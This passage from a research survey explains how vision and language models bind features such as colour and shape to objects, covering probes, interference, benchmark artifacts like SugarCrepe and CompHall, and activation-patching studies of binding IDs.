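Nobody can compute H(O | Z) directly for a large model, so Huang and colleagues train a probe to predict which objects are present and measure its cross-entropy loss, L. This loss equals H(O | Z) plus the probe's own error, so, apart from sampling error, H(O) − L can underestimate the true information but not overestimate it.

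Their main test used images with 18 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes, and H(O) was 39.9 bits. The model was DINOv2-Large, which was trained on images without captions. It produces a vector for each small patch of the image and a summary token, a single vector for the whole image.

| Probe | Input | Bits recovered | Share of 39.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | summary token | 5.7 | 14.3% |
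| Quadratic | summary token | 17.9 | 44.9% |
| Deep network | summary token | 19.4 | 48.5% |
| Attention, then quadratic | patch vectors | 36.8 | 92.2% |

Some of these bits come from knowing the features alone. For instance, a scene with no yellow can't contain a yellow square. With that information subtracted, the linear probe recovered only 0.8% of the rest, the quadratic probe 37.9% and the deep network 42.4%.

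The summary token therefore appears to hold less than half of the binding information. A better probe might find more, but the deep network had many times more parameters than the quadratic probe and recovered only 1.5 bits more. The linear probe did much worse than the near-perfect CLIP probes, probably because these scenes had 18 objects instead of two. CLIP did only a little better than DINOv2 when Huang and colleagues tested it on similar crowded scenes.

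### What "quadratic" means here

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of coordinates, while a quadratic probe can also multiply coordinates together. Suppose a scene has two objects, one on each side. One is red and the other blue, and one is a cube and the other a sphere. Let p be +1 if the red object is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and define q the same way for the cube.

| Left | Right | p | q | p × q |
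|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | blue sphere | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| blue sphere | red cube | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| blue cube | red sphere | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| red sphere | blue cube | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The cube is red exactly when p × q is +1. A linear probe computes w₁p + w₂q + k. Its scores for the two red-cube scenes add up to 2k, as do its scores for the two blue-cube scenes. It therefore cannot score both red-cube scenes above both blue-cube scenes.

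Left and right are only an illustration, and the real token may use something else to link colours with shapes. But Huang and colleagues found a similar structure. They tested a probe that extracts a colour part and a shape part from the summary token and multiplies them, using the same colour weights for every shape and the same shape weights for every colour. Its loss was only 2.4 bits higher than the unrestricted quadratic probe's.

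The quadratic probe's success means that the summary token contains more than a list of features, because multiplication cannot recover binding information that the vector doesn't contain.

### How a summary loses one object

Patch vectors preserve binding more easily because the colour and shape of an object appear in the same place. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tests what happens when a model combines these patches. It uses the dual encoder SigLIP, with classifiers trained to identify a small target among 10 to 50 other objects. In each swap pair, the target exchanges its colour, shape or both with another object, so the overall mix of colours and shapes stays the same.

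Chance pair accuracy was 2.8%. A classifier using SigLIP's summary vector scored 3.2%, and one using the average of all patches scored 3.5%. A classifier that learned which patches to attend to scored 93.5% without being given the target's location. All three classifiers were at least 99.6% accurate when the target appeared alone.

Averaging causes this loss by diluting the change. If a swap affects M of N patches, the average moves by only M/N of the typical change in those patches. SigLIP has 729 patches, so averaging shrinks a change in four of them to about 0.5% of its original size. Differences among the other objects also move the average.

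On photographs, the classifiers had to answer two questions about different objects of the same kind, such as the colours of two animals. Pair accuracy was about 4% with summaries or averages, 17% with learned attention and 33% when the researchers supplied the target's location. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to noisy colour labels. They may be right, but they don't report human accuracy on the same pairs, so the patches could also lack some of the information.

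Whether binding information is missing or unused depends on the part of the model. Patch vectors can contain nearly all of it while a summary of the same image has lost much of it, and CLIP's comparison fails to use what its summary vectors retain.

### A readable direction may not be one the model uses

A successful linear probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. Almost any network preserves some information from its input. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on untrained encoders with random weights, and the probes still identified objects with 60% accuracy from captions and 71% from images.

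Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested for use by changing the image vectors inside three generative models. They took a direction a for one object, such as a red square, and a direction b for another, such as a blue triangle. They then changed each image vector h to

h′ = h − (h · a)a + (h · a)b

The change counted as a success if the model reported the blue triangle, stopped reporting the red square and still described a third object correctly.

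| Source of the directions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probes | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Averages of vectors for each object | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

Interventions along the probe directions almost never worked, even though the probes were trained to detect the objects. Interventions using the averages often did, so the models were using information about these objects, but the probe directions were the wrong ones for controlling it. A failed intervention along a probe direction therefore doesn't show that the information is unused either.

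### Interference between similar objects

A model can also have binding information but use it unreliably because similar objects interfere with each other. People who briefly see a green square and a red circle sometimes report a red square, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. Campbell and colleagues argue that vision-language models make similar errors because they use the same colour and shape codes to represent all the objects at once.

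They estimate the risk by counting feature triplets. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and could lead a model to report a yellow X. If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets can be found by multiplying two counts for each object and adding the results:

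| Object | Others of the same colour | Others of the same shape | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| green X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| green triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow circle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| red square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This scene has two triplets. Turning the red square green raises the number of triplets to three, because the green triangle now shares its colour with two objects. The number of objects stays the same, so triplet counts can distinguish interference from crowding.

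Campbell and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Errors increased with both the number of objects and the number of triplets. The models were also perfectly accurate when searching for a green circle among red circles, however many there were. When they searched for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and much lower in crowded scenes.

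Counting accuracy was nearly perfect up to about five objects and then fell sharply. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. This is evidence of interference in general, but it is little evidence about binding, because attaching a colour to the wrong object makes no difference when all the objects are the same. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

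Savietto and colleagues looked for interference inside newer models. They measured how similar the target's vector was to the closest vector among the other objects, and found that search accuracy fell as this similarity rose. The correlations were strong, from −0.69 to −0.97, but they were calculated from averages over groups of trials, which usually makes correlations look stronger. Crowded scenes are also more likely to contain an object very similar to the target, so part of the effect may come from crowding.

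A search task can overstate binding too. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and it was over 80% accurate with up to 35 objects. But every other object is either red or a sphere, not both, so the number of red objects plus the number of spheres exceeds the total number of objects only when a red sphere is present. A classifier could therefore succeed by counting features without binding them, although with 35 objects the count would have to be very precise.

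### Attending to one object at a time

People avoid much of this interference by looking at objects in turn. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same approach helps models. It first showed that when Qwen2.5-VL searched for a target, it attended more to objects that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither.

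Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained one version of the model to answer directly and another to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. Both were nearly perfect at finding a single target among 49 other objects. When the images contained more targets, which should make the search easier, only the version that wrote down coordinates kept working. It also attended much less to the distractors. They conclude that the direct version had learned a statistical shortcut, but don't identify it.

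After training on scenes with at most ten objects, the pointing version also did well on scenes with 11 to 15, while the direct version fell to 0%. The direct version had never seen an answer above ten in training, which makes the comparison less informative. The pointing version also numbered the objects as it went, so it could read the total off the last number. But numbering alone can't explain its success, because a version that kept the numbers and descriptions but replaced the coordinates with dots did worse.

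The coordinates may help because these models use location to keep track of objects. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that vision-language models bind features using internal markers for location, and traced binding errors to failures of these markers.

Haputhanthri and colleagues also showed that the models use their attention to individual objects, which a probe could not show. In Molmo-7B, a model already trained to point, replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates. In Qwen2.5-VL, they blocked the attention heads most responsible for this behaviour from attending to the image, and accuracy dropped substantially. Blocking randomly chosen heads had little effect.

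Pointing is still far from a general remedy. Haputhanthri and colleagues had to train the model separately for each task on examples that listed every object's position. On real photographs, pointing helped the model count beyond its training range, but it counted poorly even within that range, with or without pointing.

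## When does a higher score not mean better binding?

Training on swapped captions raised NegCLIP's score on one of ARO's word-order tests from 46% to 86%. If that training taught the model to link words to the right objects, its score should also rise on tests whose wrong captions look as natural as the right ones, and it should still accept a correct caption that has been reworded. When researchers tried both checks, much of the apparent progress disappeared.

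### Captions that give themselves away

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to pass the existing tests without using the images. They used two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar. Each model picked the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten tasks from three tests, at least one of them beat all 17 versions of CLIP.

On ARO's attribute test, the plausibility model scored 83%, well above CLIP and above NegCLIP's 71%. The grammar model scored 74% and 76% on the two order tests, where guessing would give 20%. The result for relations is less certain, because the plausibility model's 62% beat the best CLIP score that Hsieh and colleagues measured, 54%, but not the 63% that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported.

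Simple rules had produced the wrong captions by swapping, replacing or shuffling words, which often gave nonsense like "olives and grapes inside a plate". Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement test in three steps. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions under instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical. People then removed any that were still true of the picture, since changing "a child" to "a girl" may leave a caption correct. The last step balanced what remained. For each item, let

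g₁ = plausibility(right caption) − plausibility(wrong caption)

g₂ = grammar(right caption) − grammar(wrong caption)

Hsieh and colleagues sorted the items into a grid by g₁ and g₂, and kept equal numbers from each cell and the cell with both signs reversed. For every item whose correct caption sounds better, there is one whose incorrect caption sounds better by about the same amount. Any rule based only on these two scores is therefore right about half the time, and the two text-only models scored 49 to 50%. Because the balancing guarantees this, their result does not rule out other clues in the text, as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge.

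They also rebuilt the older, rule-made kind of test from the same COCO captions, which allows a direct comparison on swaps:

| Model | Rule-made swaps, % | SugarCrepe swaps, % |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ordinary captions | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| NegCLIP | 94.4 | 75.3 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 |

Hard negatives added almost 26 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the rule-made swaps and 4.5 on SugarCrepe's. Ordinary fine-tuning had already added 7.6 points on SugarCrepe, so more of NegCLIP's improvement there came from training on COCO captions than from training on swapped ones. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had learned to recognize artificial captions. That probably explains most of the gap between the two gains from hard negatives, though some of it may reflect familiarity with one way of swapping words.

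Swaps remained hard after the repair. The best of the 17 CLIP models got 97% right when the wrong caption named a different object, but only 67% when it swapped two objects. The corresponding figures for attributes were 88% and 75%.

Models that generate text have a similar problem. Researchers often score them by the probability they assign to each caption, which can favor fluent captions over accurate ones. In *An Examination of the Compositionality of Large Generative Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Li and Liang (2023) replaced the images in several tests with random noise. CLIP fell nearly to chance, while LLaVA, an early generative model, lost little. LLaVA picked the right caption over scrambled ones 98.6% of the time, but its accuracy fell by nearly a third when the wrong captions were fluent descriptions of unrelated photographs. When Ma and colleagues also cut the right caption down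 to its nouns and adjectives, LLaVA usually chose one of the fluent, unrelated captions instead. It scored 27%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three captions.

### Rejecting any caption that has changed

A model trained on hard negatives sees many altered captions, all of them wrong. It could reduce its training loss by learning to detect alterations without learning which ones change the meaning. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this with hard positives, which are small edits that leave a caption true. For "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative is "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive is "cutting board near pan". For "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard positive puts the door first and keeps each adjective with its noun.

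Each of 56,191 images came with its original caption, a correct rewording and a wrong caption. A model passed if it scored both correct captions above the wrong one. Random guessing would pass a third of the time, and two experts passed 97 to 100% of a sample. The table covers the word-replacement items. Its last two columns are derived from the accuracy figures and from what Kamath and colleagues call brittleness, the share of items where the wrong caption scores between the two correct ones.

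| Model | Original beats wrong, % | Both correct captions beat wrong, % | Only the original does, % | Only the reworded one does, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62 | 47 | 15 | 8 |
| NegCLIP | 69 | 52 | 17 | 5 |
| DAC-LLM, trained on replacements | 88 | 49 | 39 | 1 |
| Trained on hard negatives and hard positives | 69 | 58 | 11 | 6 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 17 | 17 |

DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives and on extra captions written by a language model. It beat CLIP by 26 points on the usual measure, but by only 2 when the reworded caption also had to outscore the wrong one. DAC-LLM fell 38.7 points between the two measures, the largest drop in the study. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to win two comparisons, and a model that guesses loses 17 points. But in almost all of its errors, DAC-LLM scored the original caption above the wrong one and the reworded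 caption below it. On average, it gave original captions 0.160 and scored reworded captions (0.131) slightly lower than wrong ones (0.134).

The evidence from swaps is weaker. NegCLIP passed 57% of those items, against 50% for CLIP, so its training helped somewhat. In 14% of them, the original caption outscored the wrong one but the reworded caption didn't, and in 12% the reverse happened. A model that rejected every altered caption would show a much larger gap between those two figures. The replacement items also rely on fixed synonyms for just 38 words and phrases. Some of the synonyms are unusual ("chestnut" for brown grass), and a model might score a caption lower just because it contains a rare word.

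Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP on both kinds of edit. This model passed 58.0% of the replacement items, compared with 55.7% for their model trained only on hard negatives. Its accuracy on the original caption alone was lower, at 69.0% compared with 73.9%, so the usual score would rank the better model lower. Learning to ignore one type of harmless edit also did little for the other. A model trained only on swaps passed 51.6% of the replacement items.

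### CompHall: what does the fine-tuning teach?

In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) ran a wider set of checks on three generative models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. CompHall, a test built for the study, has 2,860 questions about photographs, each with a correct answer and two hard negatives. The questions cover spatial relations, colours, counts and part-whole relations.

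The part-whole questions did not test vision, because models could answer most of them without the photograph. For example, one question about how the man and the pants are related has "The pants is wearing the man" as a wrong option. On 500 further questions of this type, six models scored 66 to 95% when a plain grey image replaced the photograph. Under one of two prompts, all six scored higher with the grey image than with the real one. LLaVA-1.5 scored 90% without the photograph and 83% with it. These questions include swaps, but a swap is useful only if both arrangements are plausible, and pants wearing a man is not.

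Chodavarapu then fine-tuned the models on 1,996 CompHall questions. In the first attempt, about 97% of the positions that counted towards the training loss were mistakenly image placeholders rather than answer text. This evidently damaged LLaVA-NeXT badly, as its score on a separate counting test fell from 63.1% to 12.6%, but its CompHall score barely changed, from 53.0% to 52.5%.

With the loss corrected to cover only the answer, the three models responded differently on CompHall itself. LLaVA-NeXT gained 6.9 points with the photograph and 3.6 without it, and the photograph contributed more to its spatial answers than before training. Idefics2 did not change significantly. LLaVA-1.5 gained a statistically insignificant 2.6 points with the photograph and 5.4 without it. Before training, the photograph raised LLaVA-1.5's score on spatial questions by 8.8 points. Afterwards it made no difference,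 so the model had mostly learned to guess better from the text.

CompHall's training and test questions come from the same templates, so Chodavarapu also used CV-Bench, an independent test in which models choose between two spatial relations, such as left and right. Control models trained on only some of the CompHall questions show which ones mattered. Accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial questions, in percent:

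| Model | Before | All CompHall types | Spatial questions only | Other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 64.5 | 57.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 62.8 | 85.9 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Idefics2 | 63.8 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 66.1 |

Training on the full set raised scores by 3.2, 23.1 and 6.0 points. For both LLaVA models, nearly all of the improvement required spatial training questions. For Idefics2, the other question types alone produced almost half as large a gain as the spatial ones, so some of its improvement may come from practice with the format.

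These figures are averages of two runs with the answer options in opposite orders. In the published order, LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.7 points and Idefics2 only 0.8. With the options reversed, LLaVA-1.5 lost 0.2 points and Idefics2 gained 11.3. Before training, Idefics2 had scored much higher in the published order than in the reversed one, and the training removed that imbalance.

The two runs also yield a form of pair accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in both orders. With two options, a model that changes its answer when the order changes is right exactly once, so pair accuracy equals average accuracy minus half the share of questions on which the answer changed. It rose from about 45% to 48% for LLaVA-1.5, from 49% to 80% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 47% to 52% for Idefics2. Random guessing would give 25%. LLaVA-NeXT clearly got better at the task, and the improvement depended on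 the photographs, since its accuracy without them stayed close to 50%.

It is less clear that hard negatives caused the improvement. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% on CompHall when Chodavarapu trained it on the correct answers alone, and 51.5% when it also learned to rank the correct answer above the wrong ones. But this comparison covers only LLaVA-1.5, the model that gained least, so it doesn't show what produced LLaVA-NeXT's 23-point gain.

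The improvement also depended on the type of question. On true-or-false statements about spatial relations, the largest gain was about 3 points, for LLaVA-NeXT after spatial-only training. Training on all types didn't improve any model's counting on CV-Bench, though spatial-only training added about 4 points for LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2. LLaVA-1.5 also became more likely to report absent objects. On the hardest part of POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in the picture, "yes" is the correct answer half the time. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" 43% of the time before training and 62% afterwards.

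### Do binding errors go with hallucination?

People often justify this kind of training by arguing that poor binding causes hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image. If so, a model should hallucinate more about the images whose CompHall questions it gets wrong. Chodavarapu tested this on 200 images, measuring hallucination by asking up to six questions per image about whether an object was present. Half the questions were about objects listed in the image's annotations, and half were about objects not listed.

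The correlation was about −0.05 for all three models, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.19 to 0.09. It is negative, as expected if higher accuracy goes with less hallucination, but indistinguishable from zero.

Chodavarapu reads the interval as excluding a moderate correlation. That holds for the two measured quantities, but perhaps not for the abilities behind them. There were only 423 CompHall questions for the 200 images, or about two each, so the accuracy for each image is a very noisy estimate. This noise pulls correlations towards zero. If only 30% of the variation in each measure were real, an underlying correlation of −0.6 would appear as about −0.18, which is still inside the interval.

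The comparison has other weaknesses. LLaVA-1.5 answered the presence questions for all three rows, so both scores come from the same model only in the LLaVA-1.5 row. An object missing from the annotations may still be in the photograph. The CompHall scores include part-whole questions that can be answered without the photograph, and saying whether an object is present does not require binding. The study therefore does not support the idea that binding failures cause hallucination, but it is too noisy to be strong evidence against it. A better test would use free-form descriptions, where a model might attach a colour from the photograph to the wrong object.

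### From a forced choice to free writing

In a test like BLiMP, the model only scores prewritten sentences. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) asked whether those scores predict what the model writes when it generates text itself.

One study tested a claim known to be false, that English-to-German translation systems constantly use the vague noun "Ding" (thing). Each pair contained a correct translation and a copy with one noun replaced by "Ding". A small system, trained to imitate a larger one, preferred the correct version in 94.7% of pairs. It hardly ever makes this error in its actual translations, although the other 5.3% of pairs suggest that it sometimes does.

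In one example, the system gave its own translation of a sentence about a committee voting on an appointment a score of −0.09, where closer to zero means more probable. The human translation, which used different words, scored −3.61, and an incorrect copy of it containing "Ding" scored −2.34. The wrong sentence scored higher, but the system was very unlikely to produce either. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pair from another machine's translation, the correct version scored −0.09 and the "Ding" version −1.25.

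The small system's accuracy rose for every error they tested when the pairs came from machine translations:

| Error in the wrong version | Pairs from human translations, % | Pairs from machine translations, % |
|---|---|---|
| "Ding" in place of a noun | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Genitive where German needs a dative | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Missing negative prefix | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Missing clause | 71.3 | 86.3 |

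Translation systems hardly ever make the errors in the top two rows. They do make those in the bottom two, the only rows where a sizeable gap remained. Machine translations also tend to avoid awkward constructions, so part of the rise in scores may come from easier sentences. Vamvas and Sennrich accept this because they want to predict what the system will normally write. They still recommend human-written pairs for testing how it handles unusual text.

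This problem mainly affects tests that score prewritten outputs, such as BLiMP or tests that rank captions by probability. In a test like VitaminC, the evidence is prewritten but the model produces the verdict, so the score measures the model's own output.

### Do syntax probes predict BLiMP scores?

A model's score on minimal pairs may also be a poor guide to what it represents internally. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the activations of 32 language models, then tested whether models whose structure was easier to recover did better on BLiMP. None of the three types of probe significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP as a whole. Of its thirteen areas of grammar, only one showed a significant link, the agreement of words like "herself" with their antecedents. A control probe with no information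 about syntax also predicted accuracy in one area, irregular word forms, so an isolated link of this kind may be due to chance.

With only 32 models, though, a real relationship could easily go unnoticed. The best overall result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. The comparison of individual sentences is more convincing. Agarwal and colleagues picked four difficult sets of pairs and checked whether the probe found the crucial link in each sentence, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed only 40 to 60% of the time, about as often as two unrelated coin flips would match.

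They conclude that probing fails to reveal what a model knows about syntax. It seems safer to conclude only that these probes may have measured something real that plays little part in how the model chooses between the two sentences. Savietto and colleagues showed in image experiments that a probe can find a direction the model doesn't use.

### Why pairs are still worth comparing

None of this makes the comparison of probabilities arbitrary. Hu and colleagues add a simple model of errors to their formula for string probability. Suppose a speaker makes a grammatical error with small probability ε and there are K equally likely errors to make. If s is the correct sentence for message m and s′ contains one error, then approximately

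P(s) = P(m) · (1 − ε)

P(s′) = P(m) · ε(1 − ε) / K

P(s) / P(s′) = K / ε

The ratio is large because ε is small, so a model that has learned how people write should prefer s, however odd the message is. If s′ suggests a different message m′, the ratio becomes

P(s) / P(s′) = [P(m) / P(m′)] · K / ε

and a likely enough m′ can reverse the preference, as when GPT-2 preferred "The moon emerge" to "The moons emerge".

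Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The two sentences in a pair tended to be probable or improbable together, but less so the more their meanings differed. In smaller sets with human ratings, pairs that people rated further apart also tended to differ more in probability.

The theory also explains why text-only models do so well on captions. "The horse is eating the grass" and "The grass is eating the horse" are both grammatical, so the error term drops out and only the ratio of the two messages' probabilities, P(m)/P(m′), remains. Without the image, comparing the sentences' probabilities only measures which event is more likely. Grammar pairs control for plausibility by keeping the message fixed. Swap pairs about evidence have to change the message, so their designers must control for plausibility in some other way.

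### Controls for a sound test

A blind baseline is the obvious first check, but the blank input needs checking too. Given a grey image, the models in Chodavarapu's study answered "0" to between 32 and 99% of CV-Bench's counting questions, and "0" was almost never correct. Their blind scores were therefore below chance and didn't measure how guessable the questions were. Photographs from other questions might work better as the blind input. Crossing two captions with two images, as Winoground does, gives stronger protection against guessing.

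A test should also include an edit that doesn't change the right answer. For the approval record, the edited version could be "Ben approved the invoice and Ana approved the refund". The claim that Ana approved the refund is still supported, so a model that stops labeling it as supported is reacting to the change in wording.

Reversing the order of the options can show whether a model favors a particular word or a particular label, two biases that look alike in the published order. On the true-or-false statements, the untrained LLaVA-1.5 favored the word "true", choosing it 74% of the time in one order and 98.5% in the other. LLaVA-NeXT favored the option labeled A, choosing it 79% and 85% of the time, regardless of which word was there.

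People need to check the pairs. For *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian counterpart of BLiMP, annotators rejected a pair if it was implausible, if both sentences were grammatical, or if more than one thing had changed between them. CompHall had no human check, and its counting answers come from annotations that may miss small or half-hidden objects.

Test items should be new to the model in wording as well as content. Chodavarapu removed 160 CV-Bench questions whose photographs also appear in CompHall, then trained models only on questions with the answer "left" or "right" and tested them on "above" and "below". LLaVA-NeXT's score on the CV-Bench "above" and "below" questions rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions. On CompHall's 41 "above" and "below" questions, the same model scored 41.5%, slightly lower than before training. With so few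 questions, the drop could be chance. But "above" and "below" had appeared in its training only as wrong answers, so it may have learned to avoid them. That habit would lower its score on CompHall, where the wrong options can include "left" and "right", but not on CV-Bench, where the only options are "above" and "below".

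## How do language models bind entities to attributes internally?

A minimal-pair score records what a model answered, but not how it found the answer. Probes on vision encoders had already found binding information that was not reflected in the models' scores. With open models, researchers can also run both members of a pair and move activations from one run into the other, which is called patching. In language models, patching has shown in fair detail how a model looks up which attribute belongs to which person, at least in short texts.

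### Patching one prompt into another

Take the swap pair in which Ana and Ben exchange the refund and the invoice, and end both prompts by asking what Ana approved. Activation patching then works like this:

1. Run the model on the original record and on the swapped one, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original again, but at one chosen word and layer, insert the activations saved from the swapped record.
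3. Let the model finish and see whether it answers "refund" or "invoice".

If the answer changes to "invoice", the inserted activations contained information that distinguishes the two records and affects the output. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not use that location, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

A changed answer is still ambiguous, because the inserted activations could contain the word "invoice" itself or only an instruction about where to look. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, separated these possibilities in small networks trained on arbitrary tokens. In terms of the approval example, their design uses three prompts:

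| Prompt | Right answer | Place of Ana's pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refund, Ben invoice. Ana? | refund | first |
| Ben invoice, Ana refund. Ana? | refund | second |
| Ana invoice, Ben refund. Ana? | invoice | first |

The top two prompts have the same answer, so if copying activations from the top prompt into the middle one makes the network answer "invoice", those activations must have encoded something like "use the first pair". Copying them into the bottom prompt would then leave its answer unchanged, whereas copying the word "refund" would change it. Li and Webb found that two attention heads in the first layer passed on the pair's position, and that many heads in later layers together fetched the attribute.

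### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used patching to work out how larger models bind entities to attributes. In their main task, the model is told that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and it has to name the city where one of them lives. For Bob, it must link him to Thailand and recall that the capital is Bangkok. Most of the experiments used a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters.

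They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label, called a binding ID, and attaches it to both the name and the country. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's ID. They write the activations for an entity e and an attribute a in pair k as

Γ_E(e, k) and Γ_A(a, k)

The functions Γ_E and Γ_A combine a word with an ID, and nothing else in these activations should affect the answer.

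One prediction, which Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability, is that a country can be replaced without disturbing the rest. They replaced France's activations with those of a country from a prompt about two other people. They froze the activations of the other names and countries so that the change couldn't spread to Bob. The model then favoured the new country's capital for Alice and still favoured Bangkok for Bob. When they replaced Alice's activations as well, the model favoured the new capital for the new name and showed no clear preference when asked about Alice.

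Another prediction, position independence, is that the ID is not just the word's location in the text. These models add location information separately at every layer, so Feng and Steinhardt could change where an activation appeared to be without changing the activation. Moving the two names past each other made almost no difference. Moving the countries past each other raised the probability of whichever one came later, for both people, but did not swap which country was bound to which person.

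The simplest way to combine a word with an ID is to add two vectors:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f represents the word and b the ID. Nobody can observe b_A(0) or b_A(1) directly, but their difference is enough to exchange them. Feng and Steinhardt estimated it by subtracting the activations of countries in the first pair from those in the second and averaging over 500 samples, so that the countries themselves cancelled out:

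Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

They then added Δ_A to France and subtracted it from Thailand:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f_E(Alice) + b_E(0) | unchanged |
| France | f_A(France) + b_A(0) | f_A(France) + b_A(1) |
| Bob | f_E(Bob) + b_E(1) | unchanged |
| Thailand | f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) | f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0) |

Alice now shares an ID with Thailand, so the model should place her in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The prompt still says the opposite. The next table gives the share of answers that agreed with the prompt:

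| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The scoring compares only the two candidate answers, so an intervention that only destroyed the binding would give about 50%. Scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city as its answer. The intervention creates a swap pair inside the model but leaves the words and their content vectors unchanged, so a model that only matched features would not change its answer.

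The IDs also transferred between tasks. In prompts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs and added difference vectors from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with vectors from a task about people's favourite foods and 71% with vectors from one about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors and 33% for guessing. But models don't always use separate IDs. In a multiple-choice task, a 13-billion-parameter model stored the link between an answer and its letter directly in the activations for the answer text.

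### Order of mention

Since Δ_A is the average difference between second and first countries, the IDs might just encode order of mention. The position test doesn't rule this out, because it changed the apparent locations of activations that the model had already computed. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for this order directly. They used lists of seven objects in labelled boxes and applied principal component analysis to the activations for the boxes, to find the directions along which they varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction followed the order in which the boxes appeared.

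Moving the first box's activation along this direction changed its contents in the model's answer. In one example the list runs coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat:

| Steps along the direction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object at that place in the list | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

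The model repeated "map" and skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each position in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or jump over the next. They found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models. This suggests that the binding ID is more like a position in the list than an arbitrary tag, and that neighbouring positions are easy to confuse.

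### Three ways to find the answer

If models relied only on order, they should have trouble with long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order does become unreliable, and that models have two other ways of finding the answer. They compare three mechanisms:

- Positional: find the answer through the place of its group in the list.
- Lexical: find the group that contains the word in the question.
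- Reflexive: follow a pointer to the answer word itself, which the model worked out earlier.

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with word order. These models can pass information only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activations for "Tim" can't include information about tea, because that word comes later, although the activations for "tea" can include information about Tim. To answer a question about who loves tea, the model therefore needs some other route back to Tim.

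In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which they don't. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last word of the second prompt into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer:

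| What the copied activations contain | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| "Second group" | jam |
| "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

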